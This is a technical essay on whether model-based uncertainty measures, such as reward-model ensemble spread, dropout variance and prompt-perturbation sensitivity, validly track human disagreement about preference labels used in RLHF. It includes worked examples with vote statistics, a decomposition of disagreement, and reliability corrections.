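# Do Model-Based Measures of Uncertainty Track Human Disagreement About Preferences? Testing Construct Validity

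## Preference labels and the model measures that stand in for disagreement

Preference data record which of two responses people like better. Developers of large language models use these data to teach a model what people want, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People often differ over which response is better, and developers could treat an item differently if they knew how much people disagree about it. Most datasets do not contain this information, so researchers use a proxy based on the behaviour of models, such as how far several models disagree about the same item. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Here, the question is whether the proxy captures human disagreement or only something else that makes model outputs vary.

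### One pair, five votes

An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses A and B, and a label for the preferred one. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, includes a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Response A works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while Response B leaves the choice to personal taste in 53. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) lists this pair among those on which the annotators, the people who supply the labels, disagreed.

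Suppose five annotators judge the pair and three of them prefer the long answer. The vote share for A is p = 3/5 = 0.6. The variance of the vote is p(1 − p) = 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. The entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = 0.673, compared with 0.693 for an even split.

| Votes for A and B | Vote share p | Variance p(1 − p) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
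| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.673 |

Variance and entropy rank two-way votes in the same order, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Variance is easier to interpret because twice the variance is the chance that two people drawn at random from a large population with that vote share would disagree. Five votes are still a small sample. If 80% of all potential annotators prefer A, five annotators drawn at random will be unanimous about a third of the time.

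### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

People cannot rate every response a language model produces during training, so developers train a second model to do it. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

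The formula can represent divided preferences. If the necklace pair enters training with all five votes, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, at which the formula returns 0.6. If the pair enters with only the label "A", a 3–2 vote can't be distinguished from a 5–0 vote. The fit to that label keeps improving as the gap widens, and only other, similar pairs in the data limit the gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps information about the split by training on soft labels from several annotators instead of a single merged label.

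### Why the votes are usually missing

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that most datasets in natural language processing record only one annotation per item. When several people label the same pair, researchers usually merge their labels by majority vote. HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators per pair, but its original release also left out the samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues got the individual annotations of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref released, and found diverging preferences in 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref, which the merged labels had hidden.

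Some projects collect many votes on each pair and then train only on the clear cases. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of preferences between images, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and the developers trained on the pairs where confidence between annotators exceeded 95%.

Other datasets contain no human votes because their labels come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 60,000 pairs, bases its labels on GPT-4's scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of only 59–68% for this dataset and notes that many of its pairs are near-ties. An LLM judge's label does not indicate whether people would have disagreed about a given pair.

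Pooled labels also distort the evaluation of LLM judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared LLM judges with pooled human labels and found that the judges often seemed to match or beat people where human raters disagreed. With a properly matched human baseline, humans led overall on all three benchmarks.

The obvious remedy is to ask several people about every pair and keep all their answers, but that is expensive, whereas the models are already available.

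### Three proxies

Ensemble spread, a proxy for disagreement, is the variance in the scores that several reward models give the same item. Researchers train the models on the same task from different random starting points, often as small separate output heads on one shared network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls ensembles the predominant approach.

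Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network. When it is left on at prediction time, each pass through the model is a sample from a range of plausible models. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a plain account of this. Dropout variance is the variance of the predictions over repeated passes.

Perturbation sensitivity, a proxy for disagreement, is how much a model's verdict changes when a researcher alters the input or the instructions without changing their meaning. For example, the researcher might reword the prompt given to an LLM judge.

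### What people use them for

The most common use of these measures is to filter or re-weight training data. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), a method for training with fewer labels, keeps an ensemble of reward models and computes the entropy of each member's predicted preference for each candidate pair. If the average entropy exceeds 0.6, the method drops the pair as "intrinsically ambiguous". That threshold corresponds to a predicted preference between 0.29 and 0.71, so the method would drop the necklace pair if the ensemble's predictions matched the five votes. The experiments cannot test whether predictions match human votes, because a deterministic reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. Removing the filter made little difference to performance, which stayed close for most of training and fell modestly behind in the second half.

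Dropout variance can instead raise a pair's weight. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets each pair's initial weight to exp(u − γq), where u is the dropout variance, q is the mismatch between the model's average prediction and the label, and γ sets the balance between them. The reasoning is that the model has most to learn from pairs with high variance. Similarly, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only prompts on which an ensemble of models fails to reach a consensus, while several methods in the *RewardUQ* survey penalise or filter out uncertain samples. These choices serve different purposes and need not contradict one another, but they show little agreement on what a high value means.

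*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts model uncertainty to a more unusual use, deciding which responses count as equally good. Given the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one leading reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3. It scored Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3, slightly below a player who had won nothing that year. A wide gap in scores is thus poor evidence that people would agree on a preference. The paper's method runs the reward model four times with dropout, estimates the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a set margin, and gives the responses the same reward if they probably do. When all correct answers to a prompt were assumed to be equally good, this made four reward models better at recognising ties but somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad.

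Work in this area also rewords prompts, but so far mostly to average out the effect of wording. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate the quality gap in each UltraFeedback pair under three differently worded prompts. They took the median over wordings and the mean over models, then gave pairs with a large, confidently rated gap more influence on training. The prompts also differed in emphasis (one put safety first, another usefulness), so differences in ratings between them are not purely an effect of wording. As a promising extension, the paper suggests reducing the influence of pairs on which the ratings disagree, which would use the variation itself as a proxy for human disagreement.

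Proxies are also used to choose which items go to a labeller. In AERO, the language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble picks the best one. The prompts with the most scattered picks go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest. On one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, this took 31,500 label requests where ordinary online training took 64,000, and the resulting model scored higher on an outside benchmark (15.3% against 12.9%). In a separate test on a Llama model, choosing the same proportion of prompts at random worked less well. The scatter therefore identifies prompts where a label helps the model, which is a good reason to use it to save labels. These results are not evidence about human disagreement, because no people took part in the labelling.

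Some human checks on such pipelines exist, but they tend to test whether labels are correct rather than how much people disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which existing labels to keep and which to reverse, then compared the results with human judgments. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. These figures don't show how divided people were on each pair, since a label can match the majority preference even when two in five people prefer the other response.

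Model-based measures most need to track human disagreement when they are used to decide where a model should reflect several views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, separates three goals: presenting the range of views that people hold, answering faithfully from a specified perspective, and reproducing the frequencies with which people give each answer. A developer pursuing the first or third goal has to know where people differ. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on individual votes to predict a distribution of scores, and proposed a way to find and remove divisive items in a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. On some of the items they found, the judge penalised systems for refusing an unsafe request or for asking what an underspecified prompt meant.

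*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits an ensemble of eight reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who preferred it. Because of this training, disagreement among the models reflects disagreement among annotators. That isn't guaranteed in an ordinary ensemble, which isn't trained on vote shares.

### What a wrong proxy costs

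If an ensemble were trained on merged labels in which longer answers usually win, every member would learn to score the 356-word answer in the necklace pair higher. The spread would be near zero, so the pipeline would not detect any disagreement. A language model trained on this pair would then learn to answer such questions at length, although two in five people preferred the short reply.

An ensemble can also disagree about a pair of answers when annotators agree. Suppose a prompt is about an obscure database language, and five annotators who know the language all prefer the same answer. The training data contain almost nothing similar, so the ensemble members differ more or less at random in how they score the two answers. A filter that treats this spread as a sign of controversy would discard the pair and its label, even though training on that label would have reduced the spread.

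When a model assigns equal probability to every answer, Baan and colleagues ask whether this means that all the answers are plausible or that the prediction can't be trusted. Disagreement within an ensemble is ambiguous in the same way. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on one set of about 50,000 pairs, found that they disagreed, and concluded that the disagreement reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences". That may be true, but all ten were trained on the same labels, so the differences between them are not differences between ten groups of people.

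A natural first test of a proxy is whether it correlates with human votes, and some proxies do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), for example, found that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human coders. Such a correlation does not show that the proxy responds only to disagreement. Hard items may divide people and also make models disagree, in which case a measure of difficulty alone would correlate with the votes too. A proxy for disagreement should rise when people disagree and stay low when they agree, regardless of how unfamiliar the item is to the model, how hard the task is, or how the prompt is worded.

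## What disagreement can mean and what labels can reveal

A split vote over two responses can have several causes, and a proxy might track one and miss the others. Suppose a large population votes on the necklace pair, one vote each, and divides evenly. Everyone may find the choice close and could easily answer differently tomorrow. Half the people may always want the full answer while the other half always want the short one. Or nobody may care, and people pick a response only because the form requires one. If there are two stable groups, a developer could give different people different answers. If everyone wavers, there are no such groups to tailor answers to, and if nobody cares, either answer is acceptable.

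*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the term "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be correct. Labels can also differ because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, or several answers are correct.

### Three numbers for one pair

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe all of these cases with three numbers. Score a preference for response A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no strict preference as 0, and imagine asking one person about the same pair many times. The average of that person's answers is their lean, m. Someone who always picks A has a lean of 1, and someone who picks A three times in four and B otherwise has a lean of 0.5. For the whole population:

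- μ is the average preference, the mean of m across people.
- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance of m across people.
- α is the share of answers that express no strict preference, such as ties and abstentions.

Most preference forms have no button for the third kind of answer. The model assumes that people who have no preference then choose by tossing a fair coin. The three explanations of an even split look like this:

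| | μ | τ | α | Two people differ | One person, asked twice, differs | People choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two stable camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

### What one vote per person leaves open

With one forced vote per person, the three cases produce identical data. A fair coin adds nothing on average, so each person's expected vote equals their lean, and the expected vote across the population is μ. Because a vote can only be +1 or −1, its average determines its distribution. The share of votes for A is therefore (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. Collecting more such votes gives a more precise estimate of μ but no information about τ or α.

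Saravanan and colleagues also work out how much remains open. For a given μ, the labels are compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits arise because people who are often indifferent can't also lean strongly to one side. If 60% of the population votes for the long necklace answer, μ is 0.2, so α can be anything up to 0.8 and τ anything up to 0.96. τ is 0 if every person picks the long answer 60% of the time, and 0.96 if 60% of people always pick it and 40% never do. The vote would also be 60% if 20% of people firmly preferred the long answer and the other 80% had no preference and tossed a coin.

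The variance and entropy of a vote depend only on the vote share, so they have the same ambiguity. Even a proxy that predicted either one perfectly would not show whether a pair divides people into camps.

The right response to disagreement can depend on its cause. Saravanan and colleagues consider a system that must decide whether to average over the disagreement, personalise its answers or ask for more information. If two populations produce the same votes but call for different decisions, any rule that uses only the votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. In simulations, such a rule performed close to chance. Repeating questions to the same people made it possible to identify stable camps, and adding a "no preference" option made it possible to identify indifference, but both were needed to make all three decisions reliably. The simulated data came from the model itself,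 so they illustrate the mathematics but are not evidence of how real annotators behave.

The assumption that indifferent people choose as if flipping a fair coin is generous. Suppose 40% of people are indifferent and pick the response shown first 75% of the time, while the rest divide evenly. The first response then gets 60% of the votes although μ is 0. When the size of such a bias is unknown, forced votes don't even identify μ.

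### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same person the same question again shows whether votes differ because people hold stable, opposing preferences or because each person's own answers vary. For any two votes U and V, each scored +1 or −1, the product UV is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The chance that they differ is therefore (1 − E[UV])/2, where E[UV] is the average of UV.

If the votes come from two people drawn independently, E[UV] is μ × μ. If both come from one person, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first except through that person's lean, the average product for that person is m². Averaged over the population this becomes μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Therefore:

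D_diff = (1 − μ²)/2

D_same = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

Here D_diff is how often two people differ, and D_same is how often one person differs from their own earlier answer. If two people differ 50% of the time and one person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time, τ/2 is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so τ is 0.6. At an even split, τ can be at most 1, so 60% of the variance in the votes comes from stable differences between people.

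Quite different populations can have a τ of 0.6. One might consist of two equal camps whose members choose their own side 89% of the time. In another, 30% of people might always choose A, 30% always choose B, and the remaining 40% choose at random. τ measures how much of the disagreement would persist, but it does not show how many people hold firm views.

Studies rarely ask the same person to judge the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed the literature on natural language processing and found that researchers rarely report how consistent annotators are with themselves. A recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two responses to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their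 pairs again. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences between the responses, so these were not trivial choices. Each participant judged a personal set of pairs, so the study has no D_diff and can't give a value for τ. It does show how much wavering could limit τ. D_diff can't exceed 50%, so on shared pairs a D_same of 32% would limit τ to 2 × (0.5 − 0.32) = 0.36. The limit would be higher if some of the 24 changes were moves to "about the same", which the form also allowed.

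Other judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Agreement between annotators was modest by comparison. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.61. Most of that disagreement was therefore probably persistent. The annotators judged similarity rather than preference, but the contrast with the 68% figure is a reason not to apply an estimate of τ from one task to another.

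Behaviour during the task is weaker evidence. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses before choosing. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. The paper interprets this rereading as indecision. The finding is consistent with some split votes coming from indecision, although people with firm views may also reread a close pair.

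The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lean is fixed. If people remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency, D_same will be too small and τ too large. Habits can have the same effect, since an indifferent person who always picks the longer response will appear to have a stable preference for length.

### What a tie option adds

Asking people the same question again can't distinguish wavering from indifference, because both make their answers inconsistent. A "no preference" option measures α directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks (18%) were ties. A forced choice would have recorded each tie as a vote for one side.

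How often people declare a tie depends on the person as well as the pair. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual annotators declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Some may need a larger difference between the two items before they choose one, so a measured α partly reflects personal thresholds.

A single button also can't distinguish raters who think two responses are equally good from raters who find them too different to compare, so each view needs its own option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models each rater's view as a set of acceptable answers, of which a forced choice records only one. Two raters with the same set can therefore give different labels without disagreeing.

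### Information from other pairs

Saravanan and colleagues treat each pair separately. Their model does not restrict how a person's lean on one pair relates to their lean on another, and they prove that any allowed values of μ, τ and α can occur together across a dataset. Assumptions that link pairs could therefore add information that the theorem does not use.

A dataset that records who gave each label can reveal stable differences between annotators, even if no one labels the same item twice. For example, the people who prefer short answers to some prompts may also prefer them for other prompts. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found a similar pattern in ratings of emotional scenarios. The researchers split the scenarios each person had rated into two halves and measured how that person's ratings departed from other people's in each half. The departures in the two halves correlated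 at about 0.66 to 0.69, even after adjusting for how people used the scale.

That approach requires annotator identities and enough labels per person. With anonymous votes, a researcher would have to assume much more, for example that there are a few types of people and that each type weighs length, tone and accuracy in a fixed way. Even these assumptions may not be enough. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis in which two-way comparisons failed to identify such differences between people, while richer answers, such as rankings, could. Where linking assumptions produce an estimate of τ, the obvious way to check it is to collect repeat labels on a sample of pairs.

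### Whether a label expresses a preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions much later. He concluded that many respondents had no stable attitude to measure, and such answers are now called "non-attitudes". *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that preference data contain many non-attitudes. It also describes constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

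Ghafouri and colleagues draw some of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions don't describe ratings in general because the selection includes only unstable ratings. The classification also depends on judgments about which content could support a real preference. Scores for single responses may also be less stable than choices between two. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

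In the model, a non-attitude behaves like a coin toss, which makes a person inconsistent but adds nothing to τ. A constructed preference is harder to classify. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, one can reasonably call this a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating it the same as an answer that reflects no preference or one that follows the wording of the question.

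The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The researchers judged each annotator's consistency from ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than from answers to repeated questions. They divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts on a theme can therefore look inconsistent.

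The comparison also splits the annotators at the median, and the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. In the simulation described in the appendix, majority labels from five annotators in the more consistent half differed from those of the full group on 17 prompts. Using only the less consistent half changed the label on 11. The paper does not explain how 18.6% follows from these counts. The result is good evidence that majority labels depend on which annotators a dataset keeps, but much weaker evidence that the excluded ratings were noise.

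Consistent disagreement can also come from different readings of the instructions, so consistency alone cannot show that annotators' values differ. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on, and each may apply the same reading every time they label an item. Ghafouri and colleagues would respond to these different readings by rewriting the instructions, whereas a difference in values might call for personalisation.

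Differences in expertise can also cause persistent disagreement, even when a question has a correct answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement with three sources of error: the difficulty of the item, stable differences between annotators, and momentary lapses. In one of its illustrations, an annotator with medical knowledge correctly accepts the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, while another rejects it, and each gives the same answer twice. Difficulty need not cause disagreement, because a misleading item can lead everyone to the same mistake. τ therefore measures stable differences between annotators, whatever their origin. Finding out why people differ requires other evidence, such as the reasons that later studies found in real preference data.

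### Whose votes count

All three numbers for a pair are specific to a particular population. The general public can be divided over a pair that specialists judge unanimously, and both measurements would be correct.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for such differences in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of items, so the majority within a group often depended on how ties were broken. The groups named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous. The groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these, including 9.2% where they named opposite winners.

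Chance could explain a good part of this. If four people are drawn at random from a population in which 80% prefer A and split into two pairs, the pairs will pick opposite winners in 11% of the cases where both are unanimous, even though they don't differ systematically. Regrouping the four MultiPref annotators at random would show how much of the 9.2% comes from the difference between experts and crowdworkers. However, three LLM judges agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority, which suggests that the groups do differ systematically. Noisier expert labels could produce a gap in the same direction, although Jha proposed that explanation and then withdrew it because the more consistent judges showed smaller gaps.

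The six models in the dataset ranked in the same order whichever annotators' labels were used, but Jha estimates that with twenty models at least one would almost certainly change position. Averages can be stable even when the labels of individual pairs are not, and a proxy for disagreement has to work on individual pairs. A study that checks a proxy against expert votes tests it only for experts, so the result may not hold for chatbot users.

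### How well a few votes measure a split

Researchers usually check a proxy against the split among a handful of annotators, but this criterion measure depends heavily on chance. If 20% of a population dissents on a pair, three annotators drawn at random are unanimous 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³) and four are unanimous 41% of the time. A proxy that correctly flags the pair as contested will therefore often appear to be wrong.

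Chew and colleagues explain that, in classical test theory, the reliability of a measure is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Here, each score belongs to a pair. In a hypothetical dataset, half the pairs have no dissent and half have 20% dissent. A researcher marks a pair as disputed if its annotators are not unanimous, and a perfect proxy gives 1 to every pair with dissent and 0 to the rest. The table shows how well this proxy would appear to perform. AUROC is the chance that a proxy ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair above a randomly chosen undisputed one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

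| Annotators per pair | Pairs with 20% dissent that look unanimous | Reliability of the mark | Correlation of the perfect proxy with the mark | AUROC of the perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A correlation of 0.56 would normally look mediocre, yet no proxy could do better on this dataset with three annotators per pair.

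Psychologists have a standard correction for this effect, which they call attenuation. Random error in two measures leaves their covariance unchanged on average but increases the variance of each, which lowers the correlation. Dividing by the square root of the reliabilities reverses this:

r_true = r_observed / √(reliability_x × reliability_y)

Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.47 with the split among annotators, and the split has a reliability of 0.4, about the value in the table for four annotators. If the proxy has no random error, its reliability is 1 and the corrected correlation is 0.47/√0.4 = 0.74. This estimates how strongly the proxy would correlate with the split if the whole population voted.

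The correction requires the reliability of each pair's measured vote split, which can be much lower than the reliability of average ratings or preferences. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55 for a single person's ratings of model responses, but acceptable reliability for averages over several raters. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports 0.966 and 0.975 for average preferences compared across random halves of the data. A dataset can measure such averages very well and still have too few votes per pair to measure each split. Using 0.97 in the example would raise the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.48. An estimate that is too low would overcorrect, and a reliability of 0.2 would give a correlation of 1.05, which is impossible.

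The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. This assumption fails if researchers train the proxy on the same votes they later use to test it. An accidental 3–2 split then affects both measures, so the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction inflates it further. The correction also widens the interval. If the interval around the observed 0.47 runs from 0.35 to 0.59, the interval around the corrected 0.74 runs from 0.55 to 0.93, before including any uncertainty about the reliability itself. If researchers test several proxies on the same votes and correct only for the reliability of the votes, the correction multiplies every correlation by the same factor and can't change which proxy did best.

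A more basic problem is that a reliable split may still measure the wrong thing. If everyone wavers over a pair, almost any large group of annotators will split over it. With enough votes per pair, the reliability of the split approaches 1, but the split still combines stable camps, wavering and hidden ties. The corrected figure of 0.74 would therefore be a correlation with total disagreement. Estimating the correlation with τ would require repeated answers from the same people, or assumptions strong enough to replace them.

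## What each proxy responds to by construction

Researchers compute all three proxies by varying a model or its input and measuring how much the prediction changes. People influence the result only through the labels used in training. Whether a proxy can track human disagreement depends on what the researcher varies.

| Proxy | What varies | What stays fixed | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | Random starting points, and sometimes the training data or the pretrained model | The pair and its wording | Variance across M members |
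| Dropout variance | Which units are switched off | The trained weights, the pair and its wording | Variance across T passes |
| Perturbation sensitivity | The wording | The trained weights and the meaning of the input | Average change across K rewordings |

### Ensemble spread

Let p_i be the probability that member i gives to people preferring response A, and let p̄ be the average over all M members. The spread is

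V_ens = (1/M) Σ (p_i − p̄)²

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used this variance of probabilities. *RewardUQ* instead uses the standard deviation of the members' scores for one response, which can give different results. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score from one member changes none of its preferences. Suppose three members score response A at 1, 2 and 3, and response B at 0, 1 and 2. The scores vary, but the gap is 1 for every member, so each predicts a 0.73 probability that A is preferred. If a researcher puts a band of one standard deviation around each response's mean score and combines the extremes, that probability seems to lie anywhere between 0.27 and 0.95. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a training term that pulls scores towards zero. Measuring the spread of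 the gap also avoids the problem.

How an ensemble's members differ determines what their spread can measure. In a seed ensemble, only the random starting point differs, so the spread measures how far the training data fail to determine the prediction.

Members can also train on different samples of the data. Gleave and Irving gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random for each member, so each member learned from about half of the data. This makes the spread respond to split votes, but it also makes the spread depend on the number of votes. If n similar pairs get one vote each, a share p of the votes goes to the longer answer, and each member learns the share in its own half, then the variance across members is about p(1 − p)/n. With 100 votes and an even split, the standard deviation is 0.05. With 25 votes and a 90–10 split, it is 0.06, so the less contested kind of pair has the larger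 spread because the members have seen fewer examples of it.

Multi-head ensembles save computing power, but their heads can differ only in how they use the network they share. If that network does not represent some difference between two responses, such as irony, the heads cannot disagree about it. Gleave and Irving trained the whole network for each member but still suspected that their members were too alike, because all of them started from one pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that members pretrained separately were more diverse than members that differed only in fine-tuning. But even the separately pretrained members all made the same mistake on many responses that exploited flaws in the reward models.

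Researchers can also assemble a panel of unrelated models from different developers. These models differ in training data, design and the behaviour their developers wanted, and any of these differences could split the panel. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) attributes disagreement between models to the models' limitations, and treats variation among one model's answers as the sign of ambiguity. It also warns that models with similar training data can agree when they should be uncertain. Using disagreement between models as a measure of human disagreement is a different interpretation and needs separate evidence.

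### Dropout variance

Over T passes of one trained model on the same pair, dropout variance is

V_drop = (1/T) Σ (p_t − p̄)²

Here p_t is the prediction on pass t and p̄ is the average over passes. If each response gets its own random set of switched-off units, even two identical responses can receive different scores, so the comparison should use the same set for both.

A simple case shows what the variance depends on. Suppose the last layer of a reward model adds up features, and feature j contributes c_j to the gap between the two scores. Dropout removes each contribution with probability q and scales up the rest so that the average gap stays the same. The variance of the gap is then

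q/(1 − q) × Σ c_j²

The developer chooses q, so the absolute size of the variance means little. The formula has no term for the amount of training data. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model sees more data, but this variance shrinks only if the learned contributions get smaller.

The same formula also provides an argument for dropout variance. Suppose length contributes +3 to the gap and tone contributes −3 for one pair, while both contribute +3 for another. With q = 0.1, the variance of the gap is 2 for both pairs, but the standard deviation on the probability scale is about 0.20 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The first pair involves a trade-off, and people who weigh length and tone differently would probably disagree about it. Dropout variance could therefore identify some pairs that people disagree about, provided the units correspond to considerations that people weigh,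 which ordinary training does not guarantee.

When a model also predicts the noise in its data, dropout gives two separate uncertainty estimates. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which covers models applied to pulse signals, treats the variance of the predicted values across dropout passes as epistemic uncertainty and the average predicted noise as aleatoric uncertainty. A disagreement proxy based on dropout variance uses only the epistemic estimate, although variation in people's labels should appear in the aleatoric one.

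### Perturbation sensitivity

Let p_0 be a model's preference for A under the original wording and p_k its preference under rewording k. One way to measure sensitivity is the average change:

S_pert = (1/K) Σ |p_k − p_0|

Researchers can also count how often the preferred response changes.

Many LLM judges return a verdict without a probability. If a judge picks A on half of its runs, two single verdicts will differ half the time even when the prompt is the same. A researcher who collects one verdict per wording would attribute this variation to the wording. Running each version several times and comparing the averages separates the effect of wording from the variation between runs.

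A judge can also be completely stable on a prompt that people interpret differently. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines latent ambiguity as the entropy over an input's possible interpretations, and uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where this entropy is high but the model's output is concentrated on one answer. A judge that always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give the same verdict under any faithful rewording. Annotators who interpret the word differently may still disagree, and perturbation sensitivity would not detect that disagreement.

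### Why an even split need not produce spread

Two ensembles with the same average prediction can be uncertain for very different reasons. A standard formula separates these by splitting the entropy of the average prediction into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_i) + I

H is the same entropy as for votes. The first term on the right is the mean member entropy, which is high when individual members are undecided. Researchers use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is high when members make different predictions, and researchers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Variance divides in the same way, with p̄(1 − p̄) equal to the average of p_i(1 − p_i) plus V_ens.

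| Five members predict | Average | Spread V_ens | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.396 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The members in the first row all predict that people are evenly split, so their spread is zero and their mean entropy is at its maximum. In the second row, most members' predictions are confident but on opposite sides, which gives a variance of 0.162 and a mean entropy of 0.297 nats (about 0.43 bits). *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) treats confident but contradictory predictions as a strong sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The members in the third row all predict near-unanimity, and their spread is also zero. Spread alone therefore can't distinguish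 a pair that nearly everyone agrees about from one that divides people evenly.

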